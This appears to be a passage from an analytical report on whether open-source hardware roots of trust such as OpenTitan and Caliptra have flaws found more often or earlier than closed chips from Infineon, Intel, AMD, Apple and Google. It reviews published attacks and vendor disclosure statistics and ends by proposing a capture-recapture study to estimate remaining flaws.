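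An earlier serious flaw affected another part of Infineon's cryptographic software. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and an attacker who works out the primes obtains the private key. Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which made this much easier. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing time. They noticed the structure in a large collection of keys from smart cards, without taking a chip apart or examining its software. They told Infineon in February 2017 and waited eight months before publishing, while the company and its customers prepared updates.

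#### TPM-FAIL

In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues measured how long Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) took to sign messages. On the vulnerable ones, a signature took less time if its secret number began with several zeros. The researchers kept the fastest signatures and used them to calculate the private key. They needed about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes for Intel's TPM, which runs as firmware in the company's chipsets, and fewer than 40,000 signatures for a separate chip from STMicroelectronics.

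The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate based on requirements that explicitly included resistance to timing attacks. Intel told the researchers that its TPM had used an outdated version of the company's own cryptographic library. Intel took about nine months to release a fix. The researchers tested STMicroelectronics' corrected chip themselves four months after reporting the flaw.

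#### Google, Apple and AMD

Google's Titan M, a closed security chip introduced in Pixel phones in 2018, is a useful comparison with OpenTitan because Google launched both. *2021 A Titan M Odyssey* (Rossi Bellom, 2021) reported that Google had said it intended to publish the chip's source code but never did. The compiled firmware was still available on the phones, and researchers ran it in an emulator. Quarkslab's *Attacking Titan M with Only One Byte* describes how automated testing in the emulator revealed a flaw that eventually let them run their own code on the chip. Google rated the flaw critical and fixed it in Android's June 2022 updates, according to SecurityWeek.

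Apple could not repair its flaw because it was in a boot ROM. The checkm8 exploit worked on chips in products that Apple released between 2011 and 2017, according to ZDNet's *New Checkm8 jailbreak released for all iOS devices*. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions. But a restart removed the attacker's changes, and an attacker could not access data protected by Apple's separate Secure Enclave without the owner's PIN or fingerprint. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports, still found that replacing the device was the only certain remedy.

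This flaw may not strictly count as an outsider's discovery. iClarified reported that Apple had patched it in the summer of 2018 and that axi0mX found it by studying the patch. The patch therefore revealed the flaw even though the source was closed, and it could not change the ROM in phones already sold.

The details of the two AMD flaws come from the annual security report of Intel (2026), AMD's main competitor. EntrySign affected the check on microcode, the low-level instructions that AMD can update inside a processor. AMD's processors shared a secret key for part of this check, which let an attacker forge an update that the processors would accept. RMPocalypse was in the AMD Secure Processor, the company's root of trust. While this processor set up a table that controls access to virtual machines' memory, other software could alter the table. In 2026 AMD also disclosed the two TPM flaws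 described earlier.

### What closed vendors report about their own finds

Famous attacks are a misleading guide to who finds flaws, because engineers who find them in their own company's products rarely publish papers about them. Intel's annual figures include flaws found by both its employees and outside researchers, but the company also uses these figures for marketing.

| Year | Flaws Intel published or fixed | Found by employees | Reported through the bug bounty | Other |
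|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 236 | 144 (61%) | 70 (30%) | 22 (9%) |
| 2021 | 226 | 113 (50%) | 97 (43%) | 16 (7%) |
| 2022 | 243 | 137 (56%) | 90 (37%) | 16 (7%) |

A bug bounty program pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In its report for 2021, Intel added bounty reports to its employees' discoveries and attributed 93% of the flaws to its "proactive efforts". The sum is correct, but almost half of those flaws came from outsiders. For 2024, Intel put the proactive share at 96% and reported that 53% of the 374 flaws had earned a bounty. If only outsiders receive bounties, Intel's employees found at most 47%.

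Outsiders have found a smaller share of the flaws in hardware. SecurityWeek's *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024* (2025) reports that only 21 of the flaws patched in 2024 were in hardware, and that Intel found all of them internally. Software accounted for 272, so Intel's overall figures are a poor guide to who finds flaws in a root of trust.

Intel's 2026 report has more relevant data, drawn from both companies' public notices from 2023 to 2025.

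| Firmware | AMD: internal finds | AMD: external finds | Intel: internal finds | Intel: external finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | 72 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Confidential computing, which isolates customers' data from the server's operator | 36 | 19 | 26 | 5 |

Intel cites AMD's 85 root-of-trust flaws, compared with 12 of its own, as evidence that Intel chips are more secure. AMD's count could also be higher because AMD searched harder or published more of what it found. AMD's own staff found 85% of those 85 flaws. In its 2019 report, Intel called publishing internally found flaws an important form of transparency, a standard that would favor AMD here.

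Intel gives two reasons for caution about the comparison. AMD's security processor does more jobs than Intel's, including generating random numbers, so it has more places for mistakes. The first full year in which AMD published flaws it had found internally was 2023, so a comparison for earlier years would have made AMD look better even though its chips were no safer.

Finding a flaw also does not ensure that it gets fixed. Tom's Hardware's *Intel roasts AMD and Nvidia in its latest product security report* repeats Intel's claim that, in 2024, AMD planned no fix for six security processor flaws affecting 78 product models.

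### Why the totals are misleading

The open projects' figures look as though they could go in the same table as AMD's and Intel's, but each number counts something different.

| Count | Number | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD root-of-trust firmware | 85 | Three years | Published flaws in many products |
| Intel root-of-trust firmware | 12 | Three years | Published flaws in many products |
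| Caliptra CVEs | 5 | June to August 2026 | Flaws in the March 2026 core firmware |
| Caliptra fixes | 34 | March to October 2026 | The five CVEs, other security bugs and hardening |
| NCC Group's findings in Caliptra | 26 | Two months in 2023 | Flaws and comments on an unfinished version |
| MJOLNIR's confirmed findings | 64 | 2026 | New bugs in three projects, with repeats |

AMD published about 28 root-of-trust flaws a year, and Intel about four. The same Caliptra firmware looks similar to Intel's when judged by its five CVEs, but worse than AMD's when judged by its 34 fixes in less than eight months.

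The largest gap in the data is the flaws that closed vendors find during development. In its account of 2022, Intel said that it finds and fixes most potential flaws before releasing a product, and its annual totals exclude them. NCC Group made its 26 findings at this stage, before Caliptra 1.0 existed. An equivalent review of a closed chip would normally end in a confidential report and add nothing to the vendor's public total. Open projects also leave some results unpublished, such as those of OpenTitan's laboratory evaluation.

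Severity rules also differ. MacDonald and colleagues counted missing defenses that nobody had shown how to exploit. Some closed vendors might fix one without issuing a CVE, as Caliptra's maintainers often did. Vendors also decide how to divide problems among CVEs, so one CVE can cover several mistakes.

Even a perfect count of the flaws found would not show how many remain, because a high count may come from bad code, good reviewers or both. Suppose one design has 100 flaws and its reviewers find 30%, while another has 40 and its reviewers find 75%. Both projects report 30 flaws, but 70 remain in the first design and 10 in the second.

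#### The age of the products

Open roots of trust have not been in use for long. CHIPS Alliance released Caliptra 1.0 in February 2024, so as of August 2026 any flaw in a released version had existed there for at most about two and a half years. By contrast, the Infineon flaw behind EUCLEAK was discovered after 14 years.

If an equally obscure flaw has a one-in-14 chance of being discovered each year, the chance that someone finds it within two years is 1 − (13/14)², or about 14%. An open chip with such a flaw would probably still appear free of flaws after two years. The true annual chance could be even lower, because this estimate leaves out equally old flaws that nobody has discovered.

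### Whether people find more flaws in open designs

The best evidence for openness is the number of flaws found by a modest search of public code. MJOLNIR found at least 43 distinct confirmed issues, and outsiders can see the 22 Caliptra bugs fixed without a CVE only because the development history is public. No comparable closed project has released its code and fixes for outsiders to search and count.

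The best evidence for closed review is the 72 flaws AMD found internally. A closed vendor with enough staff and the full source code can evidently find many flaws in its own root of trust.

Openness has clearly led to more published detail about flaws, but the evidence does not show that it has led people to find more flaws per line of code or per hour of work. Testing that would require the closed vendors' internal records and a count of the hours each side spent searching.

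### Whether people find them earlier

The evidence on timing favors open projects somewhat more. NCC Group found the way past Caliptra's firmware check four months before version 1.0. Researchers helped OpenTitan's developers strengthen the AES block and replace its mask generator before the production tape-out. Removing these weaknesses after production would have required new silicon. Infineon's customers, by contrast, used vulnerable chips for years.

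This contrast is somewhat unfair because it compares flaws that open projects caught in time with flaws that a closed vendor missed. The Caliptra project has also missed some. CVE-2026-11835 was in the boot ROM of version 2.1, released in September 2025, and the advisory followed 11 months later. That gap is far shorter than 14 years, but Caliptra is too new to have flaws that old.

Old flaws have turned up in both open and closed code. The EDK II network-boot flaw went unnoticed in public code for 18 years. SinkClose, a flaw IOActive disclosed in 2024, affected closed AMD processors going back to 2006, according to Intel's report.

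A closed vendor can also invite outsiders to review a product early. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown vulnerabilities, spent nine months examining Intel's TDX before its first release. TDX isolates virtual machines from the rest of a server. Intel has since published the source code of TDX's main software module, and Google and Microsoft have reviewed TDX further. Most of the early discoveries of flaws in OpenTitan also came from people who worked with the project, so access and cooperation may have mattered more than publication.

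Publishing the design probably makes such cooperation easier, because a university group can start without a contract and publish whatever it finds. There is moderate evidence that outside review before tape-out prevents permanent flaws, but much weaker evidence that the review has to be public.

### Whether outsiders find them

On current evidence, independent outsiders have found more important flaws in closed chips than in OpenTitan or Caliptra. They found 13 of AMD's 85 root-of-trust flaws, and researchers outside Infineon discovered both ROCA and EUCLEAK. People connected with the open projects found every Caliptra CVE whose finder is known and took part in the clearest academic discovery of a flaw in OpenTitan.

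Source code is only one kind of access that helps researchers find flaws. The researchers who found ROCA needed a collection of keys, and those who found TPM-FAIL needed ordinary computers. Roche could buy the devices he attacked. Few outsiders can get an OpenTitan chip that runs their test programs. The quick success of the contest on the RP2350, which also had a public boot ROM, suggests that a cheap chip and a reward may attract more attackers than source code alone.

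Publicity also influences which targets researchers choose. An attack on hundreds of millions of iPhones brings more attention than a bug in a server component that few people can name. Open roots of trust will become more attractive targets as they spread through Chromebooks and data centers.

Years of contests and academic studies of OpenTitan have produced very few confirmed fixes without the developers' help. That is fewer than we would expect if the many-eyes claim were true, unless independent finders have been submitting corrections without publicity. Defenders of openness can fairly reply that the projects have only just become worth attacking, and that AI agents now let an outsider search the code for a few hundred dollars.

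### What a fair comparison would need

Anderson suggested studying a program that had split into an open version and a closed one, because both would start with the same quality of code. No root of trust has such a pair of versions. Titan M and OpenTitan both involve Google, but they come from different generations and have different uses.

Processors that contain Caliptra may be the best substitute. The same chip runs Caliptra's open firmware and the vendor's own closed firmware, and both reach customers on the same day. A study could proceed as follows:

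1. Choose open and closed parts of similar size and age that do similar work, such as checking signatures or handling commands. They should also be in the same programming language.
2. Agree in advance on what counts as a flaw and how to rate its severity. Reviewers then judge written findings with the project's name removed.
3. Have two teams search both parts independently, with the source code and an equal number of days for each.
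4. Collect every flaw already found in each part, including those from development, with the date the mistake entered the code, the date of discovery and the finder's employer.

Having two teams makes it possible to estimate how many flaws are still there. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the teams find 20 and 15 flaws in the open part, with 10 in common. The estimate is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 remaining flaws. If the developers had already fixed 60 others, they and earlier reviewers had found 60 of about 90 flaws, or 67%. Now suppose the teams find the same numbers in the closed part but have only five in common. The estimate rises to 60 remaining flaws, so 60 earlier fixes would be only 50% of the total. Both parts would have the same public record of 60 fixes, but the closed part would have an estimated twice as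 many flaws left.

The formula's estimate is too low if both teams find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Choosing teams with different methods, such as one that reads code and one that runs AI agents, would reduce this problem. Another pair of teams could search the same parts using only the compiled firmware. The difference between the pairs' results would give a direct estimate of λ, the number on which Anderson's argument depends.

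Four reviews as long as NCC Group's review of Caliptra would take 120 person-days, not counting the extra work on compiled firmware. The hardest part of the study would be getting the vendor's internal records. S.A.F.E. reviewers already see closed firmware under nondisclosure agreements, so the Open Compute Project could ask them to pool their figures without naming the products. The study would need several chips, because a difference between a single pair might only reflect how skilled their programmers were.
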